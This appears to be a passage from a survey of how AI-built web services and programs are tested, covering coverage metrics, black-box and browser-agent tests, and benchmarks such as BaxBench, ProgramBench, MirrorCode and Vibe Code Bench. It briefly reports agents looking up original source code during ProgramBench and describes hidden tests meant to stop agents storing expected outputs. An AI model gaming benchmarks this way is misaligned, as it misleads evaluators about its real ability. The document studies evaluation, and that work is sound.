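In research on testing tools, the similar term "operation coverage" instead means the share of an API's operations, or endpoints, that a set of tests exercises successfully. Corradini and colleagues count an operation as covered if at least one request to it returns a success status (in the 200s). *RESTifAI* (2025) calls operation coverage a key metric for tools that generate API tests. *WuppieFuzz* (2025) uses a finer version that also distinguishes status codes, so a `POST /todos` that returns 201 and one that returns 400 count separately.

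At SES, Corradini and colleagues ran two such tools on five existing services with 204 operations, allowing 200 requests per operation. Each tool covered a median of 151 operations, or 74 percent. The tools had not managed to send a successful request to the other 53. They may not have found a valid value, or may not have created the record that a later request needed. Cursor's API coverage in RepoGenesis was also 74 percent, but it fell short for a different reason. Its code lacked some endpoints, or the search didn't recognise them.

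In *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026), an automated testing tool was run on 36 existing APIs, and the share of endpoints that gave it a successful response ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The share was 84.0 percent for an API with 258 endpoints but only 2.8 percent for one with 134, so size was not the main difficulty.

API coverage measures how fully a service implements its contract, whereas operation coverage measures how fully the tests exercise a service. If both the service and the tests are new, an operation without a successful response could mean the endpoint is missing or the tests are weak. Evaluators can separate these causes by first running the tests on a reference implementation that has every endpoint. Any operation the tests don't cover in that run is a gap in the tests, and a generated service could lack that endpoint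 without losing a point.

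## Testing behaviour from outside the code

An endpoint may exist but still charge a customer twice or show one customer's orders to another. Evaluators look for such faults with black-box tests. These check only the service's replies, so the same tests can grade services written by different models in different programming languages.

### One order from start to finish

Black-box tests of a service start from its API contract. Take an invented shop whose order service has these endpoints, besides the ones for signing up and logging in:

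- `GET /products/{id}` returns a product's price and the number in stock.
- `POST /orders` takes a product and a quantity, reserves the goods, and returns the order's identifier, total price and status (`unpaid`) with HTTP status 201.
- `POST /orders/{id}/payment` charges the customer and changes the order's status to `paid`. If the customer has already paid, it returns HTTP status 409 (Conflict).
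- `POST /orders/{id}/cancellation` refunds a paid order, puts the goods back in stock and changes the status to `cancelled`.
- `GET /orders/{id}` returns the order to the customer who placed it and 404 to everyone else.

The test needs two customers, Ana and Ben, and a product, say a mug that costs 8.50 euros, with ten in stock. The test can create the customers through the sign-up endpoint. But the contract has no endpoint for adding products, and the test can't write them straight into the database, because each model designs its own tables. So the evaluators would have to give every model the same file of products to load.

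In Python, the test might begin like this, where `ana` is a client program logged in as Ana:

```python
reply = ana.post("/orders", json={"product": "mug", "quantity": 2})
assert reply.status_code == 201
order = reply.json()
assert order["total"] == 17.00
assert order["status"] == "unpaid"
payment = ana.post(f"/orders/{order['id']}/payment")
```

The last line takes the order's identifier from the reply, so the test works whether a service numbers its orders or gives them random codes. The whole sequence has seven steps:

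| Step | Request | Correct result | A fault that this step exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana orders two mugs | 201, total 17.00, `unpaid` | The total ignores the quantity |
| 2 | Ana looks up the mug | 8 in stock | The service takes orders without reserving the goods |
| 3 | Ana pays | 200, `paid` | The payment code looks for the order in the wrong table |
| 4 | Ana pays again | 409 | The service accepts a second payment |
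| 5 | Ana cancels | 200, `cancelled` | The code can cancel only unpaid orders |
| 6 | Ana looks up the order and the mug | `cancelled`, 10 in stock | The service reported the cancellation without saving it, or never put the mugs back |
| 7 | Ben looks up Ana's order | 404 | Any customer can read any order |

As with the to-do list, status 201 doesn't prove that the service has stored anything, and the service may have built the reply's body from the request. Step 6 therefore reads the order and the stock again after the cancellation. Without Ana's successful request in step 6, Ben's 404 in step 7 could mean that the service had lost the order rather than withheld it from him.

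Some effects are invisible through the API. In step 4, a service could charge Ana a second time and still return 409. To notice this, the tester would have to connect the service to a simulated payment provider and count the charges it receives. The tester would also have to open the database to see whether the service stores passwords in plain text.

After the test, the evaluators reset the service. If the service never returns cancelled goods to stock and isn't reset, the ten mugs run out after five runs, and every later test that orders a mug fails at step 1, even though the fault is in the cancellation. The safest reset is to delete the container and the database and start new ones. It is faster to give each test its own customers and products, if the starting data includes enough of them.

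### Tests that fit any correct service

Even a test that never reads the code can favour one implementation. For example, a test that requires the error message "Order already paid" rejects a correct service that words the message differently. A neutral test checks only what the contract requires. If the shop's contract required only that Ben can't see Ana's order, a neutral test would accept either status 403 (Forbidden) or 404.

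Login is harder to test because one service may return a token in the reply while another sets a cookie. Evaluators can prescribe a method or write an adapter that handles each method, as Chen and colleagues did for Mono2Sls. But if the adapter mishandles cookies, every service that uses them will fail nearly all its tests, even if it works correctly.

### BaxBench

BaxBench (2025) tests generated backends in this way and then attacks them. It has 28 scenarios, each with an OpenAPI contract. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts 392 BaxBench tasks in six programming languages, or 14 versions of each scenario. BaxBench starts each backend in a container, runs functional tests, and then runs exploits, which are programs that carry out real attacks, such as requesting a file outside the folder the service is meant to share. A backend counts as correct and secure if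 it passes the functional tests and no exploit succeeds.

A program that does nothing resists every attack, so security results mean little without the functional tests. Wu and colleagues make this point about their benchmark.

In BaxBench's original experiments, three models gained 5.8 to 9.6 points in pass@1 when the prompt described the backend in OpenAPI format instead of plain text. One likely reason is that a fixed format makes models less likely to get a path or field name wrong, and a service with the wrong path fails every test that uses that path.

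Scores have risen since. Wizwand's *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench*, a page that collects benchmark results, reports 69.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 67.1 percent for GPT-5 in December 2025, counting only the functional tests. BaxBench's published rate of backends that are both correct and secure is 56.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, or 68.6 percent when the prompt lists the weaknesses that the exploits target.

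*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) examines that difference. A model that writes safer code after a reminder was already able to do so, and may only have failed to recognise that the task required it. Farinha had Claude Opus 4.5 write each of the 28 backends in FastAPI, once with each of three prompts. The first was BaxBench's normal prompt. The second added security requirements that a tool selected from a manual, using only the text of the task. The third used BaxBench's own list of the weaknesses under test, which no real developer would have.

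| Prompt | Passed functional tests | Also resisted all exploits | Share of working backends that resisted | Security tests incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 of 28 | 17 | 65% | 5 |
| With selected requirements | 21 of 28 | 18 | 86% | 10 |
| With the list of tested weaknesses | 27 of 28 | 23 | 85% | 7 |

The number of backends that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Farinha, who also wrote the manual, emphasises that the share of functionally correct backends that were secure rose from 65 to 86 percent. That share rose mainly because fewer backends passed the functional tests.

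With the selected requirements, the model failed six tasks that it had passed with the normal prompt. Two failures were plain errors, such as a validator that rejects every valid expression. In the other four, the new code was stricter than the test allowed. One backend required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test uses `pass1`. Another would not start with the 11-character secret key that BaxBench supplies. A third rejected a request containing an unknown field, and the fourth rejected one that didn't declare its content type. The task descriptions mention none of these values, so the tests in effect added unstated requirements, such as accepting a five-character password.

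Farinha also ran Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent and later replaced the disputed test values with ones based on published sources. With the selected requirements, the number of correct and secure backends rose from 15 to 20 in FastAPI and from 16 to 19 in Flask. Farinha designed this second scoring after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a scoring planned in advance. Evaluators could avoid most of the problem by choosing test data that even a strict service would accept, such as a long password.

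Strict code also interferes with the exploits. With the selected requirements, some security tests could not be run on ten of the 28 backends, often because the backend refused input that the attack needed. The refusal may be good protection, or an attacker may only need to send a longer password first.

Wu and colleagues found a much wider gap between working and secure code. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in which an agent writes the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the project. The specifications describe only what the software should do. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1 percent.

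These tasks are not typical of software, because each one comes from code where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues drew most of them from a pool of the hardest cases. They accepted a set of functional tests only if both the vulnerable and the repaired code passed it, so those tests could not have detected the vulnerabilities.

Wu and colleagues expect an agent to recognise security risks without being told, because people who ask for software rarely mention them. Farinha considers a low score on such a benchmark ambiguous, since the model may have lacked the skill or may not have been given the requirement. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never secured weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, which supports this distinction. But a customer who can't write security requirements gets an equally unsafe application in both cases.

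### Which services are hard to generate

The difficulty of a service also depends on its specification. *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications* (Yellin, 2025) specifies two applications of four microservices each. One runs a public library, and the other manages a restaurant's dishes and its customers' diets and ratings. The tests, which Yellin calls unit tests, send HTTP requests to running services. While testing one generated service, Yellin ran hand-written versions of the other three, so a failure could only come from the generated one.

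Many of the tests follow patterns that fit almost any service. One such test creates three items, deletes the second and checks that the list contains exactly the first and the third. Only the values differ between the version for books and the version for dishes. Other tests are specific to a service, such as one that checks the fine for an overdue book.

| | Library | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
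| Length of the specification | 1,399 words | 1,905 words |
| Dependencies on other services | 3 | 6 |
| Simple data fields | 22 | 25 |
| Collections of data | 4 | 5 |
| Difficulty from 1 to 5, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests passed by o3-mini's first attempts, depending on the service | 83.5–94.4% | 10.8–65.8% |

The pass rates leave out programs that did not run at all. OpenAI's o3-mini is an old model by now, but its pass rate differs greatly between the two applications. The harder application's specification is only about a third longer, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Yellin points to its more intricate business logic, external services, database integration and authentication. With only two applications, which differ in all of these respects, the study can't show how much each one matters.

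The restaurant gets nutritional data from an outside service, which returns a number for some nutrients and, for others, a message that only paying subscribers can see the value. The generated code treated every value as a number and crashed. Models also misused libraries for login tokens and returned status 400 where the specification required 401.

The most damaging error was a small one in the dish service, where the generated code often failed to convert a stored dish into a form it could return. This made `POST` requests fail, and the tests for reading dishes then failed too because there were no dishes to read. The first attempts by o3-mini passed only 23.6 percent of the tests for this service.

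Yellin then had the model write the code for one type of request at a time and put it into the hand-written service. The `GET` code passed 78.5 percent of its tests and the `DELETE` code 91.7 percent, but the `POST` code passed only 23.8 percent. The low score for the whole service therefore seems to come largely from a few faults in `POST` that were counted again in every later test. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because in the second the model also received working login code and the names of the libraries to import. Still, anyone who reads a pass rate for a sequence of requests should check where the first failure occurred. In the order service, for example, a broken `POST /orders` would make all seven steps fail.

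### Testing from the contract alone

Writing request sequences by hand takes time, and people tend to think of sensible requests. A fuzzer is a program that generates many requests, including strange ones. Schemathesis, RESTler and EvoMaster are fuzzers for HTTP services that work from an OpenAPI file.

Schemathesis generates values from the types and limits in the contract. If an order's quantity must be a whole number of at least 1, it tries 1 and some very large numbers, along with invalid inputs such as 0, −1, a word or no quantity at all. Microsoft's RESTler works out which requests depend on others. For example, it can infer from the contract that `POST /orders` produces an identifier that the payment endpoint needs. It builds longer sequences of requests from shorter ones that succeeded. EvoMaster uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes its tests and keeps those that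 reach something new, such as a status code that no earlier test has produced. For some languages, it can also measure which lines of code run, but then it is no longer testing from outside.

Without knowing anything about shops, a fuzzer can judge a reply by general rules:

- A status in the 500s means that the service failed to handle the request.
- The contract has to list the status code that came back.
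- The reply must have the fields and types that the contract gives.
- The service should reject input that the contract forbids.
- An item should no longer be available after a client has deleted it.

With the first rule alone, a fuzzer would probably find the to-do service's error on `{}` within seconds.

But if two mugs cost 17 euros and the order service returns a total of 8.50, a fuzzer won't detect the error, because the reply has the right field and type and breaks no general rule. It would also miss a cancellation without a refund, or a `GET /todos` that always returns an empty list.

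A fuzzer can test access rules, but someone has to tell it which data is private. RESTler can check whether a second user can reach something that the first user created, which would expose the fault in step 7. For a product review, however, the same result would not be a fault, because everyone is normally allowed to read it. An OpenAPI file can state that a request needs a login, but it has no standard field to say that only the owner may see an order.

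Fuzzers also test only what they reach. If a fuzzer never manages to create an order, for example, it can't test paying for one. At SES, the satellite company, two fuzzers got no successful reply from about a quarter of the operations.

Evaluators need to run the fuzzer with the contract they gave the model, not one generated from the model's code. If the model leaves out the total price, the OpenAPI file that FastAPI generates from the code leaves it out as well, and the service matches that file despite the omission.

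### The original program as oracle

When an older program does the same job, testers can send the same input to both programs and compare the outputs. With the order service, a tester would place the same order in both versions and expect the same total. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as random identifiers, the time of the order or the sequence of items in a list.

Command-line programs are easier to compare because their input and output are mostly text and files. Two benchmarks from 2026 use them to test whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its code.

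*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. An agent gets each program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It must write new source code and a build script, in any language, within six hours and without internet access. In a separate experiment with internet access, a panel of model judges flagged 20 to 36 percent of the tasks for three of the four models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code.

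An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. It had access to the original code, tried many inputs and recorded what the program did. It also measured which lines of the original its tests had run and wrote more tests for the rest. A linter flagged weak tests, such as those that only checked whether the program ended without an error. The researchers then removed every test that the original did not pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. The agents that rebuild the programs never see these tests.

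The main measure is the share of programs for which the new version passes every test. In the first results, from May 2026, all nine models scored zero. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on a softer measure, passing at least 95 percent of the tests for 3 percent of the programs. Lieret (2026) reported later that month that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task, at two reasoning settings. One solution was in C and the other in Python, so the tests accepted quite different programs.

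The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that some tests use features that an agent has no reasonable way of discovering. For example, it says the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, call two commands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues report that their audit of all 200 tasks found no test of this kind, so the essay and the audit can't both be right about seqtk.

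If the essay is right, a perfect score on such a task requires guessing the name of a hidden command. That could explain some of the zeros, but probably not the low scores on the softer measure, since two obscure commands rarely account for more than 5 percent of a program's tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* contains 50 similar tasks with stricter checks of the tests.

### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR developed the other benchmark, MirrorCode, which has 25 programs. The agent can again run the original program but not read its code. According to Epoch AI, the agent's program must print exactly the same output as the original in every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Unlike in ProgramBench, the agent can see most of the tests and run them any number of times. Epoch AI hides an average of 34 percent of the tests so that the agent can't pass by storing all the expected outputs in a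 table.

MirrorCode also allows far more work per task. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing only one on an obscure command for date annotations. Under the strict rule, this counts as a failure, although almost any user would call the program finished.

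When Epoch AI released the full benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows each attempt up to seven days, so its scores are not comparable with those from June.

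Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on ProgramBench and 56 percent on MirrorCode. The programs differ, but MirrorCode's visible tests may explain much of the gap. In ProgramBench, the agents decided they were finished in 98.1 percent of runs, so the time limit rarely stopped them. Opus 4.7's runs cost an average of only $3.81 per program. An agent that can run most of the tests finds out that it isn't finished and keeps working. The two scores therefore measure somewhat different skills. MirrorCode is closer to a migration for which a company already has tests, while in ProgramBench the agent also has to work out what to check.

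Training data could have helped the models in both cases, because most of the programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, which suggests that memorisation was not the main factor.

### What outside tests cannot judge

A program that passes all its tests may still behave differently on other inputs. Yang and colleagues found that, for 100 of the programs in ProgramBench, their tests ran an average of 79.7 percent of the original program's lines of code, compared with 56.8 percent for the developers' own tests. But the figure was only 46.7 percent for FFmpeg and 13 percent for doxygen, a tool that generates documentation, so a new version of doxygen could pass every test and still lack most of what the original does. ProgramBench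 also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a version that takes a hundred times as long could get full marks if it finishes before the test times out.

A test that compares a new program with the original also treats the original's mistakes as correct. If the old order service charged 8.50 for two mugs that should cost 17, a new service that charged 17 would fail the test. In a migration, the customer may want to keep such a mistake because other programs may have adapted to it. But passing the test shows only that the two programs behave alike, not that they are correct.

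Most people who ask a model for an application want something new, so there is no original program to compare it with. Evaluators can write a reference program themselves, as Yellin did for both applications. When Yellin's program failed a test, the error could be in the program, the test or the specification. Yellin decided each case by hand and corrected whichever was wrong, then ran the first generated programs through the same tests and found a few more errors. This improves the tests, but what counts as correct still depends on one person's reading of the specification.

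Tests that send requests directly to a service also bypass its web page. They would miss the mismatch between `title` and `text` in the to-do application, because a test written from the contract sends `text`, the field the server accepts.

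## Testing the running application in a browser

A test that uses the to-do application's web page would expose that mismatch at once. It would type "buy milk" into the form, click the button and find that the item never appears in the list. Developers have long automated such tests with tools like Playwright, which controls a real browser from a script. For the to-do page, the script might look like this:

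```python
page.goto("http://localhost:3000")
page.get_by_label("New item").fill("buy milk")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Add").click()
expect(page.get_by_text("buy milk")).to_be_visible()
```

The script needs a field labelled "New item" and a button labelled "Add". Developers who test their own page know its labels, but evaluators write their tests before the page exists. One model's page may label the button "Save", another's may use a plus sign, and a third's may have no button and add the item when the user presses Enter. The script fails on all of these pages, even though they work. Testers of an HTTP service avoid this problem because the API contract fixes the paths and field names. A web page has no such contract, since the people who use it can read the labels. Dementyev and Turner (2026) point out in *The Agents on Rails Files* that even two sessions with the same model can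 produce different, equally valid pages.

### Finding the button

The simplest solution is to put the names in the task. They can be visible labels, but test IDs restrict the design less. A test ID is an attribute in the page's code, such as `data-testid="add-button"`, that a script can find but users never see, so the model can label the button as it likes. However, people who ask a model for an application don't write lists of IDs, and an ID such as `undo-delete` reveals that the application needs an undo function, even if the description barely hints at one. A model that misspells an ID also fails every test that uses it, even though users wouldn't notice the mistake.

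Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, combined test IDs with behaviour scenarios. A scenario describes a situation, an action and the expected result in a fixed form:

```gherkin
Given the to-do list is empty
When the user adds "buy milk"
Then the list shows "buy milk"
```

A computer can't carry out these lines directly. Somebody has to write a Python function for each kind of step, and a tool called Behave then runs the functions in order. The function for the second line might be:

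```python
@when('the user adds "{text}"')
def add_item(context, text):
    context.page.get_by_test_id("new-item").fill(text)
    context.page.get_by_test_id("add-button").click()
```

The function still needs the IDs, so scenarios don't remove the need for prescribed names. The advantage of scenarios is that customers can read them and object if one isn't what they wanted.

Liu and colleagues built the benchmark from 46 popular web projects on GitHub, each small enough for a person to try out in about five minutes. Typical examples are tax calculators, simple record-keeping forms and games like tic-tac-toe. GPT-4o gave the important parts of each page an ID. LLM agents then drafted requirements, scenarios and Python steps from the source code, and people corrected the drafts. The agents often overlooked hidden conditions, such as a navigation button that appears only on small screens. The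 benchmark has 244 requirements and 703 scenarios.

GPT-4o, given the requirements in a single prompt, passed 62 percent of the scenarios and met 46 percent of the requirements, where meeting a requirement means passing all its scenarios. GPT-Engineer, a system that adds some structure around the model, raised these figures to 67 and 50 percent. The models are old, but their results still show that failures cluster within requirements. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, a requirement with three scenarios, which is about the average, would pass only 0.62³ = 24 percent of the time. The actual rate is almost twice that. A missing ID or a single faulty function could cause such a cluster. The study's error analysis attributes most failures to functions that get the required details wrong.

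A browser agent doesn't need prescribed names. It receives an instruction such as "Add the item 'buy milk' and check that it appears in the list". It looks at the page, chooses an action, looks at the result, and continues until it can judge the step. If the button says "Save", the agent clicks "Save", as a person would. The drawback is that an agent costs more than a script, takes longer, and may not act the same way twice. It can also be too helpful. These are the results one would expect on five versions of the to-do page:

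| The to-do page | Script that looks for "Add" | Script that looks for an ID | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button says "Save" | fails | passes | passes |
| The button says "Add" but has no ID | passes | fails | passes |
| The user presses Enter, and there is no button | fails | fails | probably passes |
| New items appear only after a reload | fails | fails | passes if the agent reloads the page |
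| The server rejects every new item | fails | fails | should fail |

The first three pages work, so the scripts reject some valid designs. The fourth has a fault that would annoy users, and whether the agent reports it depends on whether it reloads the page. Evaluators who anticipate this problem can prevent it by adding "without reloading the page" to the instruction.

Both kinds of test can also pass an application that fails to save data. Many pages add a new item to the list on the screen before the server confirms it, so the item may appear even if the application never saved it. A test can catch this by reloading the page and checking whether the item is still there. According to *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for building applications from designs, FullStack-Bench also tests the database interactions that accompany a user's actions.

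*WebGen-Bench*, from 2025, used an agent to test whole websites built from instructions written by people and GPT-4o. Each of its 647 test cases consists of an operation and its expected outcome. The best combination of coding tool and model, Bolt.diy with DeepSeek-R1, passed 27.8 percent of them. The paper also provides 6,667 instructions for training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open model, reached 38.2 percent after it was trained on recordings of Bolt.diy carrying out some of these instructions. Some of the low scores may have come from a lack of training on this kind of task.

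A website built from a design also has to look like that design. *Vision2Web* gives the model pictures of real websites to reproduce. An agent then operates the finished site, and a second model judges its appearance. A page can do well on one check and badly on the other, for example if it matches the picture but its menu doesn't open.

### Vibe Code Bench

Vibe Code Bench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, takes its name from "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let a model write it. Tran and colleagues therefore wrote the 100 specifications from the viewpoint of a customer who can't program. Of the applications, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker; 45 are products that someone starting a business might want, such as a site for reserving parking spaces; and 31 are internal company tools, such as one for approving purchases.

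GPT-5 drafted each specification together with its tests, and two product managers edited them. Each test is a workflow, a sequence of steps a user might take, written in plain language. The benchmark has 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps, an average of about 10.5 per workflow. A typical substep is creating an account with a certain e-mail address or clicking a button on a certain page. The published scores come from 50 of the applications, which have 473 workflows.

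The model builds each application in a container with a terminal, a browser and the database platform Supabase. It can also use MailHog, a program that catches outgoing e-mail, and a test version of Stripe. It has up to five hours, and work after that doesn't count. The evaluators then start the finished application through Docker Compose. A browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out the steps of each workflow in a fresh browser session, using separate accounts and data for each one.

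The agent can take at most 100 steps per workflow, and it marks each substep as passed or failed. A workflow passes if at least 90 percent of its substeps pass. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average score of its applications.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Workflows passed | Cost per application | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
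| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | $17.75 | 83 minutes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% | $4.15 | 32 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 minutes |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9% | $2.20 | 51 minutes |

The top two scores, from GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, have standard errors of over four points, so their order is uncertain. Of the models in the table, only GLM-5 came close to the five-hour limit on average, so more time would probably not have helped the others much. All 16 models in the study date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would presumably do better.

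Only 8.8 percent of the applications from the top five models passed every workflow, and 12.8 percent passed none, so an average of 61.8 percent doesn't mean that most customers would get a usable application. Applications that need outside services were especially difficult. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71 percent of workflows on applications without e-mail or payments, but 30 percent on those with both. Only seven applications have both, and they may be harder in other ways too.

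Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows by cause, for applications that had started. In 46.7 percent of these failures, a feature from the specification was missing. In 20.4 percent, users couldn't sign up, log in or get the right role. In another 14.8 percent, a rule blocked an action the user should have been allowed to take, most often a misconfigured database rule about who may see or change which rows. Wrong data and faulty server logic accounted for only 1.9 percent. This figure probably understates how common such faults are, because a workflow that gets stuck at the login page never reaches the data.

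Testing this way is expensive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluator, one workflow costs $1.48, so testing a model's 50 applications would cost about $700. Building them with GPT-5.3-Codex cost less, about $600. Cheaper evaluators exist, but their results can differ greatly from those of human testers.

The quality of the application a customer receives also depends heavily on luck. Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro build six applications five times each, and these builds scored 19.4 percent on average. They also took another set of the model's builds of the same six applications and tested it five times, for an average of 37.6 percent. The scores were similar across those five tests, so the difference between the two averages comes mainly from variation between builds.

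### Models that test their own work

The models could open an application in the browser and try it out while building it. Across the 16 models, the number of browser calls per application correlated with the final score (r = 0.72), and the correlation was the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for the time each model took. The number of edits hardly correlated with the score (r = 0.09). GPT-5.2 made an average of 26.4 browser calls per application, and GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4. The researchers attribute the 16-point gap between these two related models to this difference.

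Testing can plausibly help, because a model that clicks its own "Add" button will detect that nothing happens and can correct the field name. But the correlation is imprecise because it covers only 16 models, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.90. Better models may also test more because they are better at planning their work in general. Three of the weaker models, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, couldn't see images of the pages they opened, so they had less to gain from opening them.

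An experiment on 20 of the applications is more direct evidence. When the researchers switched off image input, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower, while Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode scored about the same. Seeing the page therefore seems to have helped at least two models, although they may have used the images for design as well as testing.

The results in *Partial Routing* (2026), which studies lead agents that hand part of their work to other models, fit the correlation less well. In one run over 15 applications, the two best methods scored 88.1 and 87.9, but the lead agent operated a browser in only one build with the first method and in nine with the second. This suggests that counting browser calls is a poor way to measure how carefully an agent checks its work. It doesn't show that testing is useless, because the lead could also check its work in other ways and the other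 models may have done some testing.

### Close on SWE-bench, far apart here

Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 are 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench. On SWE-bench, a model changes a project that already starts, stores its data and, if needed, lets users log in. On Vibe Code Bench, the model has to build all of this, and a login fault can make nearly every workflow fail. A moderate difference in reliability could therefore become a very large difference in score.

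Other causes probably contributed. MiniMax M2.5 was one of the models that couldn't see its pages, and the weak tests and leaked solutions in SWE-bench may have made the two models' scores on it closer than they should be. Still, somebody who chose between them by SWE-bench score would have expected almost no difference and could have ended up with an application that barely works.

### Products that grow one request at a time

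Vibe Code Bench gives the model the entire specification at the start, but customers often ask for one feature, try it, and then ask for the next, so each new feature has to fit everything built before it. Replit, which sells a platform for building software this way, has developed two benchmarks around its own business. Researchers from Replit, Georgian AI Lab and Carnegie Mellon University made the first, *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026). According to *Partial Routing*, ViBench's product descriptions come from anonymised records of what Replit's customers built. A browser agent tests the applications, and Replit uses the results, along with experiments on live users, to decide on changes to its coding agent.

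The second benchmark, *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), adds successive feature requests. It has 17 web products modelled on widely used software, each built up through about 14 requests (241 in total). Once a product is finished, a browser agent runs about 32 test plans on it (544 in total), and the build passes only if it passes every plan.

An early feature has to keep working after all the later changes. Suppose the third request for a to-do product adds shared lists and the tenth adds private items. If the model doesn't account for sharing when it writes the tenth feature, private items may show up in other people's lists. A test run after the third request would have passed, and so might a test of private items with a single user. A final test of both features together would catch the fault.

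Catasta tested nine models. Over three releases of one model family, pass@1 on the public products rose from 3 to 53 percent, while the cost per build fell by more than half. With eight public products, one build of each would give scores in steps of 12.5 points, so these figures must average several builds. Four builds per product would fit, since 1 of 32 is 3 percent and 17 of 32 is 53 percent. If so, the family's first score comes from one successful build. The rise is still far too large to be luck, though the strict rule makes it look steeper than the improvement on individual test plans.

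Replit uses the benchmark to choose the models for its platform, so it has good reason to want a test that predicts what its customers will experience. It also benefits if people read that products built without programmers increasingly work. Outsiders can check the eight public products, which Catasta released with the testing software and the grader. Replit keeps nine other products private, so outsiders can't check those, but future models are also less likely to have trained on them.

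*EvoWeb* (2026) tested 14 models on a similar task, with 320 successive requests across 32 web applications. A request can depend on something the agent built several requests earlier, and the agent doesn't see the plan of these dependencies. Runtime errors became more frequent as the applications grew, but for most models the applications almost always still built, so checking only the build after each request would have missed the deterioration.

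The third stage of Agents on Rails, from October 2026, also consists of stories with several steps. Each step is a new session in which the agent continues from whatever it left in the last one. It can't rely on its memory of the earlier conversation, so it has to understand the existing code. An agent that wrote confusing code in the first step may therefore do worse in the third, so the final score indirectly tests whether the code is easy to maintain. Tran and colleagues list this among the things that Vibe Code Bench doesn't measure.

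In the first two stages, the instructions specified enough of the code for ordinary Rails tests to work. Some tasks in the third stage start from nothing and leave the agent to design the interface, so Dementyev and Turner test the results only through a browser or HTTP requests. They also alter working interfaces to see how this affects the test results. The tests don't depend on Ruby, so the team could run the same ones on applications written in Rust.

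### Requests too vague for test cases

All of these benchmarks need a description precise enough to test, but real requests are often less precise. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026; not the E2EDev team) took 1,572 requests from one week of traffic on a company's LLM service. Human reviewers classed 764 as clear, 730 as intermediate and 78 as vague. A fixed test would suit few of the vaguer requests, because many different pages could satisfy the same request.

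Each request has short checklists of what the page should contain, instead of test cases. One user asked for a minimalist Pomodoro timer (a clock for timing periods of work) that plays a sound at the end. The checklist of functions for this request covers setting the duration, starting, pausing, resetting and playing the sound. GPT-5-chat compares the page with the list. This comparison is one of 24 metrics, and others cover layout, loading speed and accessibility for people with disabilities.

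The benchmark gives up some functional testing to be authentic, as neither of its two metrics for functionality runs the page. The judge reads the code and decides whether the function is there. It could easily overlook a timer that keeps counting while paused, which a user would notice within seconds. Some other metrics load the page, including one that checks the browser's console for errors, but this fault might not cause any. The functional score is therefore closer to API coverage than to an end-to-end test.

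The overall score also depends on which metrics people consider important. The researchers asked employees of the company to rank the metrics, kept the 141 responses that had taken more than two minutes, and turned the ranks into weights. The respondents included 39 operations staff and 22 people from the legal department, but only two designers. A different group might have weighted the metrics differently, which could have changed the winner because no model led on all 24 metrics.

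### What people vote for

WebDev Arena lets users decide directly. A user enters a request, two models each build an application, and the user tries both and votes for the better one. The votes feed into a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each LLM a score so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. On the scale familiar from chess, the probability that A beats B is

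P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are the scores. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 1,363 points, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,246. If the site used this scale, voters would have preferred the newer model about 66 percent of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 200 points to every model would not change any prediction, so a score of 1,363 doesn't show how many of the applications worked. The ranking could stay the same even if every model produced half as many broken applications.

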